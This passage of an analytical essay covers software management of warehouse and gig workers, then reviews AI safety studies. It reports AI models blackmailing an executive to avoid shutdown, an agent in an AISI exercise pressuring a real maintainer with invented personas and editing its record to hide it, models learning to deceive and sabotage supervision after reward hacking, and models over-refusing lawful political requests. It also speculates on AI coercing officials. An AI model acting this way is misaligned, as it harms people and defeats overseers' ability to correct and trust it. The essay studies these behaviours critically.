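Amazon's warehouses are a closer match. Workers scan the items they handle, so the company's software can calculate how fast each person works and detect gaps between scans, which Amazon calls "time off task". In a 2018 letter to American labour officials, a lawyer for Amazon said the system tracked each worker's rate and generated warnings and dismissals without input from supervisors. The Baltimore warehouse in question had dismissed about 300 full-time workers for low productivity in roughly a year, more than a tenth of its full-time staff. Amazon said supervisors could override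 the system.

Seven members of the European Parliament visited two Amazon warehouses in Germany and one in Poland in October 2026. According to The Brussels Times' *Amazon warehouse visit highlights need for EU workplace AI rules, says MEP*, management denied monitoring individual employees, while workers said that opaque algorithms kept raising the company's expectations of them. The denial is hard to reconcile with the 2018 letter, unless Amazon has changed its system or runs its European warehouses differently.

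Targets are also in dispute in New York, where the law requires warehouses to give workers their quotas in writing. Irizarry Aponte reported in *State Probes Alleged Amazon Safety Violations at Staten Island Warehouse* that the state opened an investigation in November 2026 into JFK8, an Amazon warehouse with about 6,000 workers. One worker complained that supervisors had asked for 150 units an hour, while messages between managers called 250 the "new normal". Amazon replied that it does not use fixed quotas.

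Both accounts could be true. Suppose a warehouse warns the slowest five of every 100 workers. It has no fixed quota, but if everyone speeds up by 10%, five workers still get warned, and the speed needed to avoid a warning rises by 10%. Amazon told California regulators that it compared workers with their peers and so had no quotas to disclose. The state did not accept this and fined the company $5.9 million in 2024.

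Scanners also leave much less room for the faked work that helped prisoners survive in the Gulag. Delivery drivers have even less privacy. In Truthout's *Amazon Workers Step Into Orwell's "1984" Every Time They Enter Delivery Vans*, a part-time driver describes an app that sets the order of deliveries and a camera that checks whether the driver yawns or looks away from the road. This is one person's account in a campaigning publication, and the driver concedes that many of the rules the camera enforces, such as stopping at stop signs, are sensible.

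### Speed and injuries

The fullest official inquiry is the Senate HELP Committee's *The "Injury-Productivity Trade-off"* (2024). Senator Bernie Sanders's staff spent 18 months on it, examining seven years of injury data and interviewing over 130 workers. They found that Amazon's workers were nearly twice as likely to be injured as other warehouse workers, according to The Public's Radio's *Amazon manipulated injury data to make warehouses appear safer*.

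Some of the evidence came from Amazon's own research. One internal study, reported in The Washington Post's *Senate probe finds Amazon manipulated workplace injury data*, estimated that a worker picking items off shelves could make 1,940 repetitive movements in a ten-hour shift, or about one every 19 seconds, before the risk of a back injury rose. Another, Project Soteria, looked at two policies from the start of the pandemic, when Amazon gave workers more time off and stopped disciplining them for being too slow. According to ABC News' *Senate report alleges Amazon rejected warehouse safety recommendations due to productivity concerns*, the study found that both policies lowered the risk of injury, and company leaders refused to make them permanent.

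Amazon calls the Senate report's premise "fundamentally flawed", arguing that if speed caused injuries, they should have increased as its warehouses got faster. Instead, its worldwide injury rate fell 43% between 2019 and 2025. The company also notes that the Senate staff interviewed only about 0.018% of its hourly workers, and says that a second internal team found Project Soteria's conclusions invalid.

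The objection about interviews barely weakens the injury comparison, which relies on injury records. Amazon's falling injury rate doesn't settle whether faster work causes injuries, because better equipment and training could have prevented more injuries than the extra speed caused. Project Soteria tests the effect of speed more directly, but its result is also uncertain because so much else changed in warehouses in 2020.

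A study in the journal ILR Review compared Amazon's robotic warehouses with its conventional ones, mostly using records from 2016 to 2019. The robotic sites had 40% fewer severe injuries but 77% more minor ones, according to IBTimes UK's *Amazon Has Deployed Over One Million Robots* (2026). If a hypothetical conventional warehouse had two severe and four minor injuries per 100 workers, a robotic one would have about 1.2 and 7.1, raising the total from 6 to 8.3. The researchers found evidence that faster work explained part of the increase in minor injuries. This fits workers' online comments that robots made the job physically lighter but doubled or tripled picking targets.

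### How common this is

Software helps manage people in most large economies. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, surveyed managers at more than 6,000 firms and reported in 2025 that 90% of the American firms used at least one program to instruct, monitor or evaluate staff. The average for four European countries was 79%. These figures include simple scheduling programs, so they are a poor guide to how many workers are managed by software like Manna.

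Gig workers, who get their jobs through apps such as Uber and Deliveroo, are under tighter control. In a November 2026 report by Eurofound, an EU agency, more than 40% of them described invasive surveillance, little autonomy and software that turns work into a game, according to Europinione's *Quattro paesi ue hanno implementato legge per proteggere lavoratori piattaforma* (2026).

Work directed by apps can pay very little. Human Rights Watch's *EU: Act Now on Gig Worker Protections* (2026) cites a survey of more than 1,000 food couriers in Paris and Bordeaux, who worked an average of 63 hours a week for less than €4 an hour after expenses. An app can get people to work these hours without guards or even a fixed schedule because many couriers in French cities are undocumented migrants with few other job options.

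### AI agents as employers

In 2026 a few people took jobs from AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own. A website called RentAHuman opened in February and let agents offer people money for physical errands. It soon claimed hundreds of thousands of sign-ups, but that figure includes people who never found work there. A Wired reporter who joined found that the jobs he was offered were largely publicity for AI start-ups.

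In San Francisco, the start-up Andon Labs put an AI agent called Luna in charge of a small shop. Luna advertised for staff, interviewed applicants by phone and hired two people. Andon Labs remained their legal employer and guaranteed their pay. The shop was partly an experiment and partly good publicity for Andon Labs, which tests AI agents. Its staff of two was tiny compared with the hundreds of thousands of workers Amazon's software helps to direct.

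Two Anthropic researchers described a much larger version on Patel's podcast in May 2025. Trenton Bricken imagined that AI could do everything except physical work. People would wear earphones and camera glasses, and an AI would watch through the glasses, tell them what to do and draw a box round each thing they should pick up. He called these people "human meat robots".

His colleague Sholto Douglas argued that once AI did the office work, people would earn most by acting as very good robots. He did not claim that AIs would want this. He expected the arrangement to last about ten years, because robots lag behind mainly for lack of training data, which companies could collect by recording people's movements. He still thought it would be "a pretty terrible decade", since people would lose their office jobs before robots had made goods cheap.

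Patel thought the average person might be better off, because physical work would become more valuable alongside AI. Shulman had made the same point about an untrained person with a headset. Whether workers would get that value depends on how many people compete for the jobs. Suppose AI raises a worker's output from $20 an hour to $60. If employers have to compete for workers, wages will move towards $60. If 50 million former office workers compete for 20 million jobs, wages will move towards whatever those people could get otherwise. Manna describes the second case. Nobody has a reliable estimate of how many directed workers an AI economy would need.

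### What separates this from forced labour

Bricken's workers would not be doing forced labour as long as they could take off the earphones and go home. People do leave Amazon, where turnover among hourly staff was about 150% a year before the pandemic. According to a 2021 internal memo, the company could run out of people to hire in the United States. A company that might run out of workers has to care what they think of the job. If robots did most of the work, people could still leave, but Amazon would have little reason to care. It already has more than a million robots and about 1.58 million employees.

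Pay could weaken in the same way. An employer has to offer at least as much as a worker could get elsewhere, which might be only a welfare payment if human labour lost its value. Low pay is not in itself forced labour, but a shared blacklist goes further than ending a contract because it also shuts the worker out of other jobs. If one ruler controlled all the food and gave it only to those who worked, dismissal would be as severe as any punishment in the Gulag.

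The law protects workers only while courts and governments can enforce it. Patel argued that people whose labour was worth little would depend on existing institutions for nearly all their influence. A government could tax AI companies to give everyone an income, for example, but only if the companies still obeyed its tax laws. He therefore wants governments to make AI easy to use legally, so that companies do not move abroad or operate in secret. This could conflict with protecting workers, since companies find rules about surveillance and dismissal burdensome.

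To use these protections, a worker also needs to know whom to sue. Amazon's delivery drivers wear its uniform and follow its app, but they formally work for separate contractors. An AI agent makes the problem worse, because it cannot appear in court or pay compensation. Luna's staff worked for an agent with a company behind it, but someone who takes an errand from an anonymous agent may never learn who is behind it.

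### The legal limits

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2831* (2024), known as the Platform Work Directive, deals with several of these problems for gig workers. If the facts show that a platform directs and controls someone's work, the law must presume that the person is an employee unless the platform proves otherwise. Workers hired through a contractor must get the same protection as those hired directly.

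The directive also requires a human to make any decision to suspend or dismiss a worker, and the platform must give reasons in writing. Platforms may not process data about workers' emotions or private conversations, track them off duty, or predict who will join a union. Staff who oversee the software must have the authority to overrule it, and the platform may not punish them for doing so.

These rules depend on national laws, which governments had to pass by 2 December 2026. Europinione reports that only Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia met the deadline, although Malta and Cyprus already treated gig workers as employees. The EU has about 43 million gig workers, and the European Commission estimates that companies wrongly classify one in five as self-employed. Governments can afford the fines for being late. When Spain failed to adopt a different directive, the EU's court fined it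 €6.8 million plus €19,700 a day (about €7 million a year).

Most of the directive covers only work organised through platforms, so it would not help a warehouse worker or the staff of Brain's restaurants. The Commission planned to publish a Quality Jobs Act on 15 December 2026, which would address management by software more widely.

California passed a broader law in 2026, the No Robo Bosses Act, which applies from July 2027. If an employer relies mainly on software to discipline or dismiss an employee, a human must corroborate the decision, and the employer must tell the employee in writing that it relied mainly on software. National Law Review's *The Robots Are Here! California Enacts AI Restrictions For the Workplace* (2026) explains that the reviewer may use the data behind the software's decision. If a faulty scanner misses a third of a worker's items, a manager who checks only the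 scanner's data will confirm the mistake. TechRadar's *California Governor Gavin Newsom signs 'No Robo Bosses Act'* (2026) describes a stricter law, under which reviewers must bring their own evidence.

The act is also narrower than a bill the governor vetoed in 2025, which covered contractors as well as employees and applied to hiring, promotion and the assignment of work. The new law would still allow Manna to give every order and time every task, as long as a person confirmed dismissals.

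A second Californian law, in force from January 2027, bans employers from using AI to infer people's emotions at work. It may not stop a headset from tracking friendliness, since the employer could argue that the software measures polite words and not feelings.

Outside Europe and California, many gig workers may have to rely on a treaty that the International Labour Organization adopted in June 2026. According to Digital Watch's *ILO adopts Decent Work in the Platform Economy Convention 2026* (2026), the treaty requires that workers can get an explanation and a human review of important automated decisions. The treaty binds only countries that ratify it.

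### Whether payment and persuasion could replace force

The writer Gregory Stock (2026) thinks a superintelligent AI would not need to enslave anyone. In *'We're the best servants anyone could dream of!'*, Stock imagines an AI that wants more power stations, chips and rare minerals, and wants people to carry phones that record them. It avoids a fight by convincing people that all this was their own idea. Stock points out that people are already doing these things, often working late into the night and spending trillions of dollars.

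This is good evidence that an AI that wanted more computers would not have to force anyone to build them today. It does little to show that AI can persuade people to serve it, because companies build data centres to make money and would stop if they expected losses. An AI would find it harder to pay or persuade people who want something it does not, such as to switch it off.

Paid workers also have less choice when the payer owns everything. An AI that earned money by selling services would have to offer people a better deal than they had before. An AI that had seized the farmland could set its own terms without guarding anyone, but it would have needed force to take the land, and would need force again if people tried to take it back.

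Stock also describes how an AI could get rid of people without violence. It would spend a century making them dependent on it and then switch itself off, and 95% of them would die within months. Unlike Butler's steam engines, this AI could threaten to withdraw what people relied on. The plan assumes that nobody would keep a power station or water supply that worked without AI, though a cautious government could do so fairly cheaply. As long as the AI still needed workers, threatening to switch off would be more useful to it than doing so.

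An AI that paid most people fairly might therefore still use force against a few. If technicians refused to repair its power stations, it could hire others who wanted the wage. But it might threaten an official who was about to shut it down and whom it could neither bribe nor convince. Threatening one official would take far less effort than guarding millions of workers, and the workers might never hear about it.

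## Coercion and obedience in tests of AI models

In a test that Anthropic published in 2025 as *Agentic Misalignment*, several AI models made threats to avoid being shut down, as an AI system might threaten an official. The test was set in a fictional company called Summit Bridge, where an AI monitored the email. The emails revealed that an executive named Kyle Johnson was about to shut the AI down and was having an affair. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude learned to blackmail by reading stories about evil AI* (2026), Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4 found out about the affair before Johnson could shut the model down, and used it to blackmail him.

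AI-run forced labour could result from an AI pursuing its own goals or obeying a harmful ruler. Researchers have run small-scale tests for signs of both in AI models.

### Blackmail in an invented company

Anthropic's 2026 follow-up, *Teaching Claude why*, reports that Opus 4 used blackmail in up to 96% of runs. Models from many other developers sometimes behaved just as badly.

Critics usually object that the scenario was contrived. Apolo, a technology company, concedes in a blog post that nobody gives Claude such prompts in real life, and that engineers don't usually share details of their affairs with the company's AI. The emails in the inbox gave the model both a reason to blackmail someone and the means to do it, so the 96% rate doesn't show how often a model would do so in ordinary use. But the test does show that a model trained to be a helpful assistant can threaten someone. Apolo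 makes a similar point, and treats the behaviour as a symptom of something wrong in the training.

Anthropic reports that no Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has blackmailed anyone in this test, but it is unclear how reassuring this is. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had learned from close imitations of the test, almost never blackmailed anyone but misbehaved in unfamiliar situations much more often than later models did. When Anthropic's researchers trained a model on examples of an AI resisting similar temptations, the rate of bad behaviour fell only from 22% to 15%. It fell to 3% when the examples also explained the AI's reasons. A much smaller set of conversations, in which an AI advised a user facing an ethical dilemma, worked equally well. Anthropic preferred that set because it was less like the test and so more likely to improve behaviour elsewhere.

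A perfect score also leaves room for rare failures. Suppose that a model would blackmail someone in one run out of 100, and that researchers run the test 300 times. The chance that they see no blackmail at all is

0.99^300 ≈ 0.05,

or 5%. Anthropic itself says that its audits cannot yet rule out a situation in which Claude would choose to take catastrophic action.

### Pressure on a real person

The Summit Bridge models may have recognised the scenario as the plot of a thriller and continued the story. That explanation would be reassuring if models behaved this way only towards fictional people.

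In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests new models, was running a hacking exercise in which AI agents had to solve a security puzzle on a simulated network. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 19 unauthorised actions that agents took against real people and organisations in 10 of the 122 runs. In the worst case, an agent running on Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public software project. It used several invented people to press the project's maintainer to approve the code. When someone challenged it in public, it edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI has found no evidence of real harm.

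Nine of the ten runs used Mythos 5, making up 21% of the 43 runs in which AISI used that model. The other used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, making up 3% of that model's 35 runs. These rates are less informative than they look because the runs were not independent. One agent left public messages offering to work with others on the same puzzle, and later agents found and used the accounts it had left behind.

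The agent was apparently trying to finish the exercise. This is the pattern Omohundro predicted for his chess robot, in which an ordinary goal gives a system a reason to do something harmful along the way. AISI's own mistakes contributed. Faulty instructions led some agents to believe the puzzle had no legitimate solution, although others broke the limits even when they had everything they needed. AISI had also left the internet open, switched off the developers' safety filters, and never told the agents to leave outsiders alone. AISI is still not sure when the agent understood that the maintainer was real, but the maintainer came under pressure either way.

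Nothing in this incident suggests that the agent aimed to rule people. The agent sought one approval from one person and had no evident use for him afterwards. To rule people, an AI would need an aim that lasted from one task to the next. There would be better evidence of such an aim if a model kept pursuing the same kind of power across unrelated jobs, such as booking travel and writing software, and gave up success at those jobs to get it. Neither AISI's exercise nor the blackmail test looked for this.

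The incident is also weak evidence that AIs could rule humans. A careful reader stopped the attack, and AISI shut down all the runs within an hour of its alarm. AISI warns that in several cases only human alertness prevented success, and a more capable agent might have got past it. Even so, deceiving a maintainer takes far less ability than holding millions of people in camps. The cooperation between agents is more relevant to Shulman's scenario, which depends on AIs working together, though these agents shared a task and did not have to agree on anything else.

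### Answers about enslaving humans

In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Jan Betley and co-authors took finished models, including OpenAI's GPT-4o, and trained them further on 6,000 requests for programming help, paired with answers that contained security flaws. When the researchers then asked the models questions unrelated to programming, some of the replies said that AI should enslave humans.

*Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (2026) reports that about 20% of GPT-4o's answers were misaligned, and about 50% of those from the later GPT-4.1. Betley and his co-authors also trained models on secure code and on insecure code presented as teaching material, but *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) notes that neither had the same effect. The teaching version is the more revealing control because it also taught the model to write insecure code, so the difference came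 from the code's apparent purpose.

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI repeated the experiment with bad advice. They generated 6,000 questions in each of several fields, such as health, law and car maintenance, trained GPT-4o on wrong answers, and then asked it 44 of Betley's questions. A model trained on wrong advice about cars suggested robbing a bank when asked for quick ways to make money. Models trained on correct advice behaved normally.

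Only about five of the 44 questions concerned power, and one of those asked the model what it would do if it ruled the world. Because that question assumes the model already has power, a tyrannical answer is poor evidence that it would try to gain power. *AuAu* (2026), a test of 17 models, gives another reason for caution about such answers. All the models agreed with many authoritarian statements in psychological questionnaires, but they expressed such views much less in realistic tasks.

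Wang and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a model's internal activity into many simpler patterns, to find out what retraining had changed inside GPT-4o. Among 2.1 million patterns, they found ten that strongly controlled the malicious behaviour, and they called the strongest a "toxic persona". Strengthening this pattern made the original GPT-4o behave maliciously, and weakening it in the retrained models removed much of their malicious behaviour.

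*Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) notes that this pattern responds to quotations from morally questionable characters. On this account, a model learns to imitate many kinds of character from its training text, and developers then train it to play a helpful assistant. Secretly sabotaging a user's code fits a villain better than a competent assistant, so training on sabotage makes the model more like a villain in general. The paper proposes that this training also damages the model's ability to keep characters distinct. This affects how seriously to take the threats, because a model that consistently played a tyrant would be more worrying than one that could not keep to a single character.

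The effect is also easy to reverse. Wang and colleagues took a model that had become malicious after training on insecure code and removed the malice they could measure by training it on 200 examples of good answers. A settled wish to enslave humanity ought to be harder to remove, although a model that hid such a wish would also give good answers.

One of their less dramatic results may be more relevant to a takeover. They trained a model on real programming tasks in which it could cheat to earn its reward. The model became more likely to deceive people and to sabotage attempts to supervise it, though it did not become generally malicious or make openly villainous statements. Shulman's AIs would need to deceive and sabotage in the same way, and would have strong reason to avoid talking about slavery.

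### Whether models act out stories about AI

Stories about AI rule might help to bring it about. Developers train their models on much of the web, which contains a lot of text about Skynet and similar fictional AIs. A model that learns from this text that AI systems seize power might do the same when someone tells it that it is an AI. Researchers call this idea self-fulfilling misalignment.

The press report *Anthropic blames dystopian sci-fi for training AI models to act "evil"* quotes the company as blaming the blackmail mainly on "internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation". The evidence in *Teaching Claude why* is more limited. Anthropic wanted to know whether the behaviour came from pretraining, the first stage, in which a model learns from huge amounts of text, or from the later training that turns it into an assistant. A small version of the later training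 hardly changed the rate of bad behaviour. Anthropic concluded that pretraining was largely responsible, and that the later training, which consisted almost entirely of ordinary chat, had failed to correct the behaviour.

Anthropic also trained a model on documents about the principles it wants Claude to follow and on stories about AIs that behave well. The blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%. This does not show where the model learned to blackmail. Pretraining text also contains many human blackmailers, in novels and court reports, and the good examples might have helped whatever the source of the behaviour.

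A direct test requires changing the model's training data. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained four small language models from scratch and varied only the text about AI. One model learned from ordinary web text, and another from web text with most discussion of AI filtered out. The last two learned from ordinary text plus millions of artificial documents, about 1% of the total, which showed AIs in dangerous situations behaving badly for one model and well for the other. The researchers then gave each model thousands of short scenarios with two possible actions. In one scenario, an AI designing its successor can make it loyal either to the developers' goals or to the designing AI's own goals.

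| Text about AI in the training data | Bad choices, scenarios matching the added documents | Bad choices, other scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Extra documents about badly behaved AIs | 51% | 40% |
| Extra documents about well-behaved AIs | 9% | 6% |

The text clearly made a difference, but its harmful effect was much weaker than its helpful one. A model choosing at random between two options would pick the bad one half the time, so the rise from 45% to 51% brought the model roughly to chance. The rate did not rise in scenarios that the extra documents had not covered. The fall to 9% cannot be the result of guessing, and it carried over to those scenarios.

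The stories did even less harm after the later training. The model given extra bad examples then made fewer bad choices than the one trained on ordinary text. Tice and colleagues suggest that a model that has seen plenty of bad behaviour may be easier to train out of it, though some other ways of adding the bad examples left the finished model worse. The good examples still helped. With an instruction to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model that had learned from them chose badly 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model trained on ordinary text.

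The experiment has other limits. The models are far smaller than the leading ones, and they were tested on choosing between two sentences, not on carrying out a plan. The researchers lacked the resources to repeat each run to measure chance variation. The experiment also provides little evidence about fiction in particular, because the filter removed safety research along with science fiction, and the artificial documents included news reports and lecture notes as well as film plots. The good examples also did not stop models from becoming malicious in experiments like Betley's.

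In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) searched a million web documents for text that activated the villain patterns found in malicious models. They found many stories about villains and domination. Further training on those stories did not reliably make a model malicious, but training on the same material rewritten as questions and answers did. This is probably because a story about Skynet describes what another machine did, while a question with a villainous answer is an example of how the model itself should reply.

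The stories seem to give models a role they could adopt, and later training has more influence on whether they adopt it. For a developer worried about Skynet, adding good examples looks more useful than trying to remove every bad one.

### How readily models follow dishonest orders

A human ruler would care more about whether an AI carries out orders that people might refuse. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues compared people and models directly in *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Nature, 2025). In their main task, someone rolls a die ten times and earns more for reporting higher numbers, which makes lying profitable.

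About 95% of participants reported their rolls honestly when they did the task themselves. When they had to specify which number a machine should report for each roll, about 75% chose honest rules. When they only had to set a dial somewhere between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit", about 15% asked for full honesty. People were more willing to turn a dial toward profit and let the machine work out the rest than to write down an instruction to lie. An official might likewise find it easier to tell a system to maximise public order than to sign an order for arrests.

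Köbis and colleagues then had 390 people write instructions in ordinary language, and gave these to 975 other people and to four models. Both the people and the models mostly followed honest instructions. Across this task and a similar one about declaring income for tax, people carried out roughly 25 to 40% of instructions to cheat as much as possible, even though refusing cost them money, while the models carried out roughly 60 to 95%.

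Warnings reduced the models' cheating but usually did not end it. An outright ban on misreporting die rolls, added to the end of the user's message, helped more than a general reminder about fairness, but a dictator would not add such a ban.

The experiment probably makes people look more independent than they would be under a dictatorship. The participants were strangers working for small sums, and nobody could punish them for refusing. In Stanley Milgram's experiments in the 1960s, about two thirds of volunteers gave what they believed were dangerous electric shocks because a man in a laboratory coat told them to continue. Officials in Xinjiang also had reason to fear prosecution if they refused. The models tested are also old, the newest dating from 2024. A request to cheat by a few cents may not trigger the refusals that developers train for more serious requests.

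### Requests to help a dictator

In March 2026, the political scientist Andrew Hall tested more serious requests in *The Dictatorship Eval*. He gave five leading models 138 scenarios he had written, including requests to build a mass surveillance system and to pick out a company's critics from its user data. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 resisted every direct request, and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro resisted most of them. Grok 4, from Elon Musk's company xAI, complied with half, and the Chinese model DeepSeek V3.2 complied with nearly 80%.

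The differences between the models almost disappeared when Hall asked for routine programming work on an existing system. The code made the system's repressive purpose obvious, but all five models did nearly everything he asked. For example, GPT-5.4 fixed a fault in a database for scoring citizens and added a feature to a system for flagging criticism of officials. Opus 4.6 sometimes raised a concern but did the work anyway.

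Most of the work of running a police state would reach a model as routine technical requests. The programmers who maintain something like Xinjiang's police platform have little reason to mention repression when they ask why a search is slow. Hall doubts that models should judge the purpose of every program they work on, since the same request could come from an ordinary public office, but he thinks they should at least be able to recognise what they are building. He used other AI models to grade the answers, and no independent researchers had reviewed the work at the time of writing.

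*The Alignment Tax*, on the blog Live in the Future, reports that a later version of the test covered 20 models, and that Claude Fable 5 refused 91% of the authoritarian requests while Meta's Llama 4 Maverick refused none. It also argues that the training behind such refusals makes a model less useful, but the test cannot show this because it includes no ordinary tasks.

*PowerBench* (Martorell, Brau and colleagues, 2026) looked at power more generally, testing 24 models on requests for help from people who wanted to gain power, reduce someone else's, or take it for themselves. The models refused 3% of requests to gain power at nobody's expense and 24% of requests to take it from others. They refused 41% of requests when a whole society would lose power and 14% when one person would.

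The models gave at least some help in the remaining 59% of attempts to take power from a society. But the requests did not mention any illegal or violent method, and people often take power from others legally, by winning an election or a promotion. The researchers also switched off the models' step-by-step reasoning, and the models might have refused more often with it on. No published benchmark of this kind puts a model in the position of Ceauşescu's soldiers, with an unlawful order from a head of state and the means to carry it out.

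When Martorell and colleagues also rewrote the requests to come from an AI agent instead of a person, the odds of a refusal roughly doubled. A rogue AI might therefore find it harder than a human plotter to recruit other AIs, unless it claimed to be human.

A repressive government might also want help with foreign propaganda. *InfoOps Bench* (Quelle, Bright and Neudert, 2026) drew on more than 2,100 real campaigns by authoritarian states to influence people in other countries. Most of the 17 models it tested helped with such work at least some of the time.

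### When a refusal helps the ruler

A model that refuses more requests does not necessarily hinder a dictator more, because it may also refuse to help his opponents. In *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) wrote requests from citizens who wanted to express a political opinion or organise something peaceful and lawful. They set each request in China, a foreign democracy and an invented country, changing only the city names and the word for the government. Models from Chinese developers were much more likely to refuse the Chinese version.

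These models refused requests to mobilise people more often than requests to state an opinion, even when the mobilisation would support the government. Studies have found that Chinese internet censors also prioritise blocking mobilisation over blocking opinions, which makes sense for a government that fears collective action more than criticism. Liu and colleagues do not claim that Chinese regulation caused the refusals, because the models also differ in their training data and design.

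The problem extends beyond Chinese politics. *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech* (Oversight Board, July 2026) found that models refused 14% of requests for flyers and poems criticising governments when the country was politically permissive, and 34% when it was restrictive. Meta set up the board to review its decisions about content. *Blind Refusal* (Pattison, Manuali and Lazar, 2026) found that models also routinely refuse to help people get round rules, including rules that are deeply unjust or come from an illegitimate authority. The same model that had tidied up the police database might refuse to tell a villager in Xinjiang how to avoid a labour transfer.

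All these tests use publicly released models, though Wang and colleagues also tested a version of GPT-4o that OpenAI had never trained to refuse harmful requests, and AISI was able to run its exercise without the developers' filters. A government with enough influence over a developer could ask for the same access, or it could retrain a model that anyone can download. High refusal rates are therefore better evidence of what a minor official could do with a public chatbot than of what a head of state could do.

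Retraining might be risky for the ruler himself. If bad advice about cars can make a model generally malicious, thousands of examples of planting evidence and threatening prisoners might do so too, and its malice might not be limited to the people he wants to oppress. He might avoid this by giving the work an innocent purpose, such as protecting the public, which is how most police states already describe what they do. Betley's teaching examples gave insecure code an innocent purpose in the same way.
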